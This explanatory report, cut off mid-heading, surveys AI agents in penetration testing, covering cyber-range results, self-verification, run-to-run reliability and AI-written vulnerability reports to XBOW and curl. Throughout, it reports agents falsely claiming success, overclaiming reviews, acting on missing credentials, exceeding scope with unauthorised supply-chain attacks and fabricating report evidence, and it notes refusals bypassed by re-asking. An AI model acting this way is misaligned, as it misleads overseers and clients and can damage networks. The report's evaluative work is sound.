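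Despite the correct verdict, the agent started tasks that depended on the missing credentials, because nothing in the scaffold stopped it. On a client's network, the same mistake could lock an administrator's account or send login attempts to a machine outside the scope. Mamun and colleagues found this pattern in several runs by both Claude models. Often the agent had taken an indirect sign, such as a program starting without an error, as proof that the program had worked.

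Agents also repeated failed steps with only trivial changes. One needed nine attempts to complete a set-up task. In the run that scored 16 of 20, the agent tried and failed 15 times to get the administrator's credentials, using about a fifth of the run's tokens. But in another case, an agent completed the first task on the expert's plan on its fourth attempt, after changing its approach. A simple cap on retries would therefore prevent some useful attempts as well as wasteful ones.

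Mamun and colleagues list both habits as signs of "loss of control". They use the term broadly, since their examples involve wasted effort and unsupported assumptions, not an agent escaping from the test network.

Lohrasbi and colleagues used five other models to judge from the logs of the best runs whether the agent had meaningfully changed its approach after a failure. For the four tested models with the most complete results, 5 of 20 judgements in the simpler scenario were "no" with the expert's plan, 15 of 20 with the model's own list and 20 of 20 with only the goal. In the harder scenario, all 20 were "no" even with the expert's plan. Each set of 20 covers only four runs, and no person checked the judgements. Still, the results suggest that an expert's plan doesn't reliably help an agent change its approach after a step fails.

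Other testing systems also often report success wrongly. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand audit of 360 runs. This was a different team from the one that ran the 40-tester trial. They gave three systems, including PentestGPT, 20 tasks that each involved a publicly known weakness. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but only 69 of those claims were valid. The rest relied on guesses, invalid routes or evidence that didn't support the claim. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the stronger GPT-5.1 brought uneven improvement.

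### A run that reached the goal and failed a required task

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote itself 20 tasks for the simpler scenario and failed only one, getting the administrator's credentials. It then got in by guessing passwords instead and read the protected file. The paper's summary lists this run's success rate as 100%, with an asterisk, although 19 of 20 is 95%.

Whether the run deserves its score of 100% depends on what a client wants to learn. A real attacker doesn't care how they reach the file, so by that standard the run succeeded. But a client who wanted to know whether an intruder could steal the administrator's credentials would care most about the failed task, which the score doesn't show. The agent also switched methods without asking anyone, which matters for the rules of engagement. Guessing passwords can lock staff out of their accounts, so on a live network a tester might need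 to phone the client first.

This run is the study's best evidence for letting a model plan. The expert's plan depended on stealing the credentials, so an agent that failed to get them and kept to that plan would probably have gone no further.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both continued after failing to get the same kind of credentials. Opus looked for a route that didn't need them, while Sonnet acted as if it had them. A rule that halts the agent after any failed task would have prevented Sonnet's error, but also Opus's success. A narrower rule that blocks only the tasks that depend on the missing result would have stopped Sonnet and let Opus continue, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether the result is missing.

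### When a model judges its own work

The researchers used the same model as agent and judge so that differences between judges wouldn't distort the comparison between models. They then checked every verdict by hand for runs on the expert's plan, including the scores of 9 of 9, but did not review the scores in the other two modes. When an agent worked from its own list, the same model chose the tasks, wrote the tests, did the work and graded it.

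The judges probably erred towards accepting too much. Lohrasbi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the caution of the judges' explanations from 0 to 1. It gave 0.92 to explanations that reported a failure and 0.70 to those that reported a success. This is weak evidence, since the rater was one of the models under test and the researchers had no human ratings to compare with.

A larger study, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found a similar imbalance in ten agents working on command-line tasks that had an official test of success. The agents checked their own work in more than 99% of cases. When a check reported an error, there was one 93% of the time, but when a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An agent's report that a step failed is thus much better evidence than its report that a step worked.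 The agents caught 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those, so only about three in ten wrong solutions ended up right.

One remedy is to use a different model as the judge. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, found that a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model judging another model accepts more wrong answers the more closely the other's answers resemble its own.

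Researchers disagree about why models seem to prefer their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies of this effect and attributed 89.6% of it to uncertainty. A model that finds a question hard is also bad at judging other models' answers to it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias that can run in either direction, with some models marking their own work down. The cause makes little difference to a client, because if an agent misreads a tool's output, a copy of the same model will probably misread it too, whether or not it favours its own work.

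Changing the evidence a judge sees may also help more than changing the judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five models the transcripts of customer-service agents and asked whether each agent had completed its task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best judge scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, largely because the judges trusted confident closing messages. In two types of task, where only the agent could change the records, 45% and 48% of failed runs ended with a claim of success. In a third type, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, 3% did. Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks might explain the gap. In a penetration test, the equivalent check would be whether the agent can produce something found only in the protected file.

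### Whether experts should still plan and supervise

Mamun and colleagues conclude that agents can provide speed and scale, but that experts must oversee them closely to keep them safe and within scope. They compare the agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions. Their results support the need for instructions, since an expert's plan clearly helped the stronger models in the simpler scenario, though the plan contained the solution. But no mode had a person supervising the agent as it worked, and the researchers didn't measure how often agents went out of scope. Evidence for supervision has to come from other studies, such as the trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, where most supervised runs had fewer scope violations than the unsupervised one.

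By contrast, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive systems at its highest level of autonomy and found that defensive systems were considerably more likely to keep a human checkpoint.

There is also evidence that human direction can hold a model back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who used an AI assistant in a live 24-hour hacking contest with 17 new puzzles. Vague instructions and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. The best agent working alone scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96. Experienced users got more out of the assistant, so the result is stronger evidence against unskilled direction than against expert planning. Hacking puzzles also suit full delegation unusually well, because the contest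 software confirms each success by checking a secret string and a bad decision harms no client.

Newer models need less help with short attacks. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on three practice machines without an attack plan, and the model reached the goal in all nine standard runs. Solutions to all three machines are public, so the model may have seen them in training. On a fourth machine, which needed a longer chain of steps, the newer Claude Opus 5 failed in all three runs. It spent almost all of its 60 decisions on surveying and testing, and in two of the runs the final record shows no exploit attempt.

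Lovelace and colleagues blame planning rather than memory, because the agent never repeated a task it had already done. Three exploratory runs are too few to confirm this, but they suggest that human planning still has some value on long attacks. The agent may need much less than a complete plan, though. It might be enough for a tester to tell it to stop surveying and pursue its best lead.

The need to check whether steps succeeded has not shrunk in the same way. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more candid than weaker ones.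 The rates may not carry over to penetration testing, because the researchers tested file review and designed the tasks to be demanding.

The Canadian conclusion therefore holds better for supervision than for planning. As models improve, an expert may be able to leave more of the planning to the agent. The expert should still decide in advance what evidence will prove that each important step worked, and have the scaffold block any later steps that depend on that step until the evidence exists.

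## How often agents succeed in simulated networks, and how much their runs vary

The designers of a simulated network, or cyber range, decide in advance what will prove that an attack worked. They can also restore the network and repeat the attack to measure how often an agent succeeds, which you can't measure from one run on a live network like Stanford's. The main series of cyber ranges comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023.

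### How the institute builds and scores its networks

AISI's experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses into a chain, so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. The agent starts with access to the network and works without human help. AISI acknowledges that its early networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

An attack on The Last Ones, the main early network, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that people would need 20 hours to complete them. A second network, Cooling Tower, centres on industrial control equipment.

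An agent's score is the number of steps it completes, and it solves the network only if it completes them all. The institute writes the list of steps, so an agent can't raise its score by splitting an easy step in two, as agents could in the Canadian experiment.

Average scores can still mislead. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs, compared with 16 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from three runs that reached the end. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

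Each score also depends on the token limit. The institute stopped these runs at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its success rate.

### From three runs in ten to every completed run

At the start of 2026, no model could finish The Last Ones. The table shows what followed, from the April test through AISI's May results to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest network so far.

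| Reported | Network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
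| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. More than a third of the time, two equally good models with nine successes in 20 runs between them would differ by at least this much. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never finished, is better evidence of a real improvement.

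The December results are much harder to attribute to luck, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even so, a perfect score over 12 runs doesn't prove perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

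Zero Energy differs from the earlier networks mainly in that the institute planted no way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the network as that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows machines are in three separately administered groups, for corporate work, management and research. The protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators' work and software that blocks attacks automatically.

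The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it. Their goal was to take control of the research machines by recovering the stored form of an administrator's password, and the institute told them nothing else. To get past the hardened services, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. The Canadian agents, by contrast, often repeated a failed step with only trivial changes. The institute's result is strong evidence for letting a model choose the next step alone on a network where it can't damage anything real.

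GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, so it is a better basis for a client's planning. At the $60 an hour used in the Stanford comparison, $168 pays for less than three hours of a professional's time. As in that comparison, the price excludes the cost of anyone who watches the agent or checks its results.

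Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Constantin adds that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's own judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier or harder

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results measure what the models can do without them. A testing firm using a public version might run into refusals, as the Stanford researchers did with Claude Code. With some models that anyone can download, refusals are easy to get past. The Decoder reports that one of these, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes declined to reverse-engineer software but would do it if asked again.

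The network's protective software could block an attack automatically, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given an attentive security team a long time to notice something. The success rate doesn't measure how much detectable activity the models produced, which matters a great deal to a red team.

The institute had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. But the router error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still never succeeded.

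Zorz also notes that the network lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The institute had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. Since the goal was an administrator's credential, turning them off may have made some steps easier.

Other differences could have made Zero Energy harder than a typical company. It was small and had no real users, cloud services or neglected old systems. An intruder on a real network can trick an employee or look for a forgotten server, like the outdated one at Stanford that only ARTEMIS managed to enter. The institute also thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve on these results.

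### The same attack, 400 times

The institute's tests mostly use about ten runs per model. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 100 runs with each of four models against one unchanging target. Earlier studies typically made one to ten runs, so they could show that a model was able to do something but gave little evidence of how often it would.

The target was a machine with three deliberately weak services: a web shop with a flaw in its handling of database queries, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that was open to anyone and held a file of passwords. Each run had up to 25 steps. The scaffold gave the model a statement that the test was authorised and an ordered list of the attack phases, and prompted it to move on if it got stuck. A run was a full success if the model broke into all three services.

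| Model | All three services | Two | One | None | Why the other runs fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Gave up at the start (8), ran out of steps (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 | Anthropic's service was overloaded (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 | Ran out of steps (23), declared the job finished too soon (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 | Declared the job finished too soon (52), gave up at the start (20), ran out of steps (3) |

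Claude Sonnet 4's 61% success rate reflects overloaded servers at Anthropic rather than the model's skill. All 39 incomplete runs lost their connection to the model because of the overload, and the scaffold didn't retry after that kind of error. Every run that kept its connection succeeded. An early draft of the study counted the overload errors as safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem then read the full logs, found no refusals by any of the four models and withdrew the claim. A client who reads only a summary of an agent's runs could make a similar mistake, taking a run cut short by an error as evidence that the network is secure.

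Apart from the overloaded runs, which were not the models' fault, 134 runs fell short. In 101 of these, about three-quarters, the model stopped too soon. This supports the design of ARTEMIS, which doesn't let the model decide when to stop. The other 33 ran out of steps, and some of them might have succeeded with a longer limit.

All four models were small or dated by late 2026, and newer ones may stop early less often. Erdem also set randomness low for three of the models but accidentally left Claude on a much higher default, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between how much Claude's methods varied and how much the others' did.

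Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. With 30 runs, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds a fifth of the time, but distinguishing models with closer success rates takes nearer to 100 runs. By the same method, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%.

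Erdem also suggests that companies could replace a single penetration test with 100 automated trials and report the success rate with a margin of error. This seems sensible on a copy of the network, but on a live network each extra run could lock an account or crash a service, so a client has to weigh a more precise figure against more risk. And 100 runs against one machine give a precise figure only for that machine.

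### When three runs share a blind spot

Suppose an agent finds a way into a network in 61% of runs, and a client runs it three times. If the runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes failure in the next no more likely, the chance that all three miss is:

(1 − 0.61)³ = 0.39³ ≈ 0.06, or about 6%

Now suppose that the 61% is an average over many clients, and that on one network in five the only way in depends on something the model never recognises. To keep the average at 61%, the model must succeed in about 76% of runs on the other networks. The chance that three runs all miss on a randomly chosen network becomes:

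0.20 + 0.80 × (1 − 0.7625)³ ≈ 0.21, or about 21%

More runs barely help when the model has a blind spot. If ten runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in 10,000, but with the blind spot it stays at about 20%. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds on 61% of networks and never on the rest, the chance is 39% however many runs the client pays for. The client can't use the reports to tell which case applies, because three runs that find nothing look the same in each.

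Erdem's data suggest that Gemini, the most reliable model, may have a blind spot. The password file on the open file server contained something an intruder could try on the remote login. Qwen2.5-Coder tried this in 57 of its 100 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. Gemini never did. Its score didn't suffer, because it usually got into the remote login by guessing the password. But a client who relied on Gemini alone would not have learned from 100 runs that the file gave away the login.

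The reason isn't clear. The scaffold let Qwen2.5-Coder keep its full history but cut the other models back to roughly their last five exchanges, so the file may have dropped out of Gemini's history. But GPT-4o-mini had the same limit and often tried the passwords. If the scaffold caused the problem, switching models without changing the scaffold might not fix it.

Variety between runs can therefore be useful, even if it makes an agent somewhat less reliable. If each order of attack phases counts as a route, GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in its 100 runs, while Gemini took 48. Erdem suggests Gemini for confirming known weaknesses and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many routes as possible. Using a mix of models could also help find more routes, and a human tester might add further variety. But several testers who all use the same model may still take the same route, as they tended to in the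 trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues.

Runs can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the target. The overload errors came in clusters. Claude exploited the web shop's flaw in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. Three independent runs would all miss the flaw 0.4% of the time at the first rate and about 10% of the time at the second. A client can easily fix this by waiting and retrying once the service has recovered, but only if the logs record the outage as an outage.

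### Why success rates differ so much between tests

In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same task and scaffold, and success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3% depending on the model. The team, from China's Fudan University, the safety organisation Concordia AI and other institutions, found that models with stronger general abilities tended to do better at breaking in.

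The agents received only the network address of a server. Each server ran one service with a publicly known weakness and either one or three secure services as distractions. An agent succeeded if it gained the ability to run any command on the server. The researchers say that many earlier tests were too easy because they revealed the names and versions of the services or even described how to break in.

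The test covers 300 servers but only 30 weaknesses, each appearing on ten servers with different distractions. A score of 69.3% could mean that the best model breaks in about 69% of the time whatever the weakness, or that it always exploits about 21 of the 30 and never the other nine. In the second case, a client could repeat the runs and still miss the same nine weaknesses. Luo, Dai and colleagues found that the strongest models failed mostly because they had inadequate tools or misused them, and less because of weak reasoning. A missing tool is more likely to cause the same failure every time.

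But the model is only part of the explanation, because one model can score very differently in different tests. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models' hacking abilities, reports an average success rate of 59% on multi-stage attack scenarios. On tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top grade, "elite". Some of the difference may arise because an agent on Zero Energy could look for whichever weakness suited it, while a task that names a particular product and objective leaves less choice. Budgets and scaffolds may also account for some of it.

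Scoring a whole attack as a single success or failure also exaggerates small differences in skill. If an attack has seven stages and an agent gets through each one 85% of the time, it completes about 32% of its attacks (0.85⁷). At 95% per stage, it completes about 70%. Real agents can retry a stage, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it helps explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could fail every time on Zero Energy while its successor never failed. On Irregular's scenarios, the gap between the two models was much smaller, 27% against 59%.

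A systematic review of 111 experimental studies, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* in 2026, found that many failures occur between stages of an attack. Markovic (2026) summarises it in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. The reviewers, from California State University, San Bernardino, divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access once gained). Agents can often manage a single stage, but when they move to the next, they lose track of which password belongs to which machine, which connections are still open and what they have permission to touch. In PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, the success rate over a whole attack was 31%.

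The reviewers say that when agents fail to move between machines, it is usually because their picture of the network is out of date and they rely on passwords or routes that no longer work. They also found that agents accept plausible output as proof of success and pass their mistakes on to other agents, so an early error can spoil later stages that the agent would otherwise have managed. The Canadian run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with a password from the wrong machine fits this pattern closely.

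A scaffold that helps the agent keep track of the network can make a large difference. According to the review, Incalmo, a research system, reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing system did so in three. Yet Incalmo submitted nothing in the Stanford trial. This was only one failed attempt, but it suggests that a high success rate in the laboratory may not carry over to a large, untidy network.

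### What a high break-in rate leaves out

A model that succeeds in every run may still produce many false positives. On Zero Energy, an agent passes if it recovers the right password data, and false claims don't lower its success rate. An agent that made ten false reports before a correct one would score the same as an agent that made only the correct one, but a client's engineers would have to investigate all eleven reports. Measuring false claims requires studies that check them, such as the audit by Yu, Li and colleagues.

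The success rate is even less informative about missed findings. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit "an attack path". One path is enough to pass, but a client who wants to repair a network needs to know about as many as possible. Because the institute planted no weaknesses, it has no complete list of them, and nobody can calculate what share the models missed. Luo, Dai and colleagues did plant weaknesses, but only one on each server they built, so an agent that finds it appears to have missed nothing.

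Simulated networks reveal little about damage because they have no customers or staff to harm. An agent could lock every account except the one it needs and still reach the goal. In the 400-run study, the scaffold blocked about 14 kinds of dangerous command, so the results don't show what the models would have done without the block. Erdem estimates that the first successful break-in came within about 15 to 30 seconds, though the figure depends on the set-up. At that speed, a person watching has little chance to stop a harmful step unless the scaffold pauses for approval.

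Tests could measure some of this harm. The 111-study review recommends that they record the risk of locked accounts and interrupted services, and the alarms that an agent sets off. It also recommends that testing systems restore every file, permission and scheduled task that an agent changes, and that researchers measure how well this clean-up works. Under its proposals, an agent would record where a password came from, who owns it and which machine it may be tried on before using it. This rule deals with scope as well as damage, because a password from one system can open another that belongs to someone else.

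Evidence conflicts on whether the newest models are better at staying in scope, which is a different ability from breaking in. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers that it depends on. AISI has also investigated unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its own exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

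Both findings about GPT-6 Astra could be true, since a model can obey a stated boundary more often and still take forbidden shortcuts when they would help it complete a task. Zero Energy can't resolve this, because when a router error opened an unplanned way into the internal network, the models used it and the test counted those runs as successes. On a client's network, a tester who found such an opening might first have to ask whether the scope allowed using it. A test of that decision would need to place a forbidden machine within easy reach, make it a quicker route to the goal, and fail any run that touched it.

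## AI-written findings and reports, and who checks them

A client learns what an agent did mainly from the report, and its engineers fix the weaknesses the report lists. For each weakness, the report must include evidence that the weakness exists, a severity rating, the likely effect on the business, and a remedy. In the hypothetical test of the insurer, the entry for the payments machine would contain a record of the attack on the spare copy, a rating of "critical", a warning that policyholders could go unpaid, and a way to close the attack route.

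A model can draft a finding's evidence, severity, business effect and remedy, but it has better information for some of these than for others. It can copy evidence from its tools' logs and infer severity from similar flaws elsewhere. The business effect is harder to judge because a server that pays out claims may look much like one that stores old invoices, so someone has to tell the model what the server is for. The remedy is often standard advice, which may not suit the client's systems.

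A model can also invent parts of a report, including the evidence. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the free data-transfer program curl, debunks one AI-written report. It attributed a crash that never happened to a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session as evidence.

Subtler errors can arise when a long test overflows the model's working memory. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a run of their testing system in which the final report contradicted evidence from three phases earlier and described files the agent had never opened. The system didn't crash or raise an alarm, because a model can't distinguish a record it has lost from one that never existed.

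The researchers also estimate how soon this happens. A model with a 200,000-token limit has room for 188,000 tokens after 12,000 tokens of standing instructions. If each phase adds 28,000 tokens, the earliest evidence starts to drop out during the seventh phase (188,000 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 6.7). If each phase instead saves its evidence to a file and passes on a 1,500-token summary, the model has room for about 125 summaries. These figures are calculations rather than measurements. A model also writes the summaries, so a reviewer still needs the saved evidence.

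### Rapid7's approval before each test

The US security company Rapid7 has built a system that takes its internal red team from scoping to the final report. Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026) describes an orchestrator agent that decides what should happen next and assigns the work to specialist agents, which survey the target, read source code, test the running system and write the report. Rapid7 based the orchestrator's logic on the to-do lists its testers kept during real engagements. The system splits the scope into components and takes each through every stage separately, because a model given a whole engagement at once produced shallow results.

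Software checks every action against the authorised scope before the action runs. The agent reports anything it discovers outside the scope but doesn't probe it. The system then classes each test of the running target as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous. The design requires human approval only for destructive and ambiguous tests, but at present a tester approves every test. Rapid7 plans to let low-risk, read-only actions run without approval in some settings.

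Rapid7 also leaves people the decisions it regards as matters of judgement, such as which attack path to follow, whether a weakness is exploitable in a given environment and what the results mean for the business. It writes that these need context that models "routinely get wrong". It treats writing up findings in a consistent format as mechanical work, which agents can do.

Rapid7 describes no separate check of the finished report. A tester who approved a login attempt knows it took place, but would have to compare the report with the result to notice that a failed login had been reported as successful. The company is also considering specialised models for rating severity and writing reports, which would make some of the judgements it now leaves to people.

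Rapid7 calls its results with Anthropic's Claude Mythos "exceptional", but this is the company's opinion of its own work. Rapid7 sells a red-teaming service, and it doesn't publish the share of findings that were valid, an estimate of how many were missed, or the number of hours saved.

### XBOW's 1,060 reports on HackerOne

The start-up XBOW has published figures on its AI agent, also called XBOW, which it entered on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for weaknesses in their systems, often for a reward known as a bug bounty. The agent reached first place on the US leaderboard and then, according to *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025), first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. The company stopped pursuing the ranking after that.

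XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports. The last column leaves out reports that were still waiting for a decision.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly without a fix so far) | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
| Informative | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New or pending | 158 | |

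The company writes that the owners of the tested systems confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, but by its own figures they had resolved or acknowledged only 433 of 886 decided reports (49%). Most duplicates are presumably real weaknesses that somebody else reported first, and counting them raises the share of valid findings to about 72%.

The "informative" reports are harder to classify. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report* uses the term for submissions with no security impact. XBOW says many of its informative reports fell into categories that the owners' policies excluded, such as flaws in other companies' software. If all 209 informative reports were real, the rate would be 96%. To interpret a single accuracy figure for a product like this, a buyer therefore needs to know how it treats duplicates and exclusions.

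These rates describe the agent's findings after human review. XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and the company doesn't disclose how many the team discarded. If the agent had produced 2,000 findings and the team had discarded 940, the table would look the same. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the 55% and 82% for ARTEMIS in the Stanford trial.

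Before that human review, automated "validators" tested each finding. For one common web flaw, in which an attacker gets a page to run the attacker's code, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW recommends checks like this, which don't use AI. He told an audience he hoped he had given them good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. However, some of XBOW's validators do use a language model.

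The ranking also rewards quantity. Over 90 days, owners rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so about two-thirds were medium or low. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*, Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, compared the agent to people who make a living from many small bugs. About half of the decided reports were duplicates, informative or not applicable. XBOW withdrew most of the "not applicable" reports itself, but somebody at another company had to read each of the others, and none of them led to a new repair.

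### What curl's maintainers received

Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in devices including phones, cars and televisions. In 2025, a team of seven assessed reports of vulnerabilities in it. These reports concern flaws in source code rather than ways into a company's network, but posts by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, give an unusually full record of what it is like to receive AI-written findings.

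Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to the curl project were "AI slop" and that about 5% of all submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. To discourage bad reports, the team added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little, according to an account of a talk by Stenberg on LWN, a Linux news site. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. The bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

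Good AI-assisted reports had begun to arrive well before that. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the team more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from this list and set many others aside as too minor to change. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) notes that remarkably few of the reports from such tools were complete false positives.

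By spring 2026, the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Better models may explain part of this, and the end of the payments may have deterred people who only wanted money. The table shows how the share of confirmed vulnerabilities changed and the results of two scans by Anthropic's models.

| Period or scan | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
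| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Claude Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

The spring figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the November scan. Of the 40 findings that the maintainers did not confirm as vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The scanner found real problems in 41 of 45 cases but greatly overstated how many of them threatened security. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its findings, compared with an average of about 43% in other reports that year. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

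Stenberg found most of the November findings so trivial that the project may reconsider taking part. But in September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had reported a high-severity flaw that Stenberg calls one of curl's worst in a long time. The project shortened its release cycle by two weeks to fix it. A maintainer who ignored the scanner because most of its findings are minor would have missed that flaw.

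The volume of reports is still straining the team. In October, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives criminals slightly longer to exploit those flaws. On 5 December, 19 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, and the team had put off another 25 scanner findings until after its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

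This work has made curl safer. By mid-November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

### What it takes to check 100 findings

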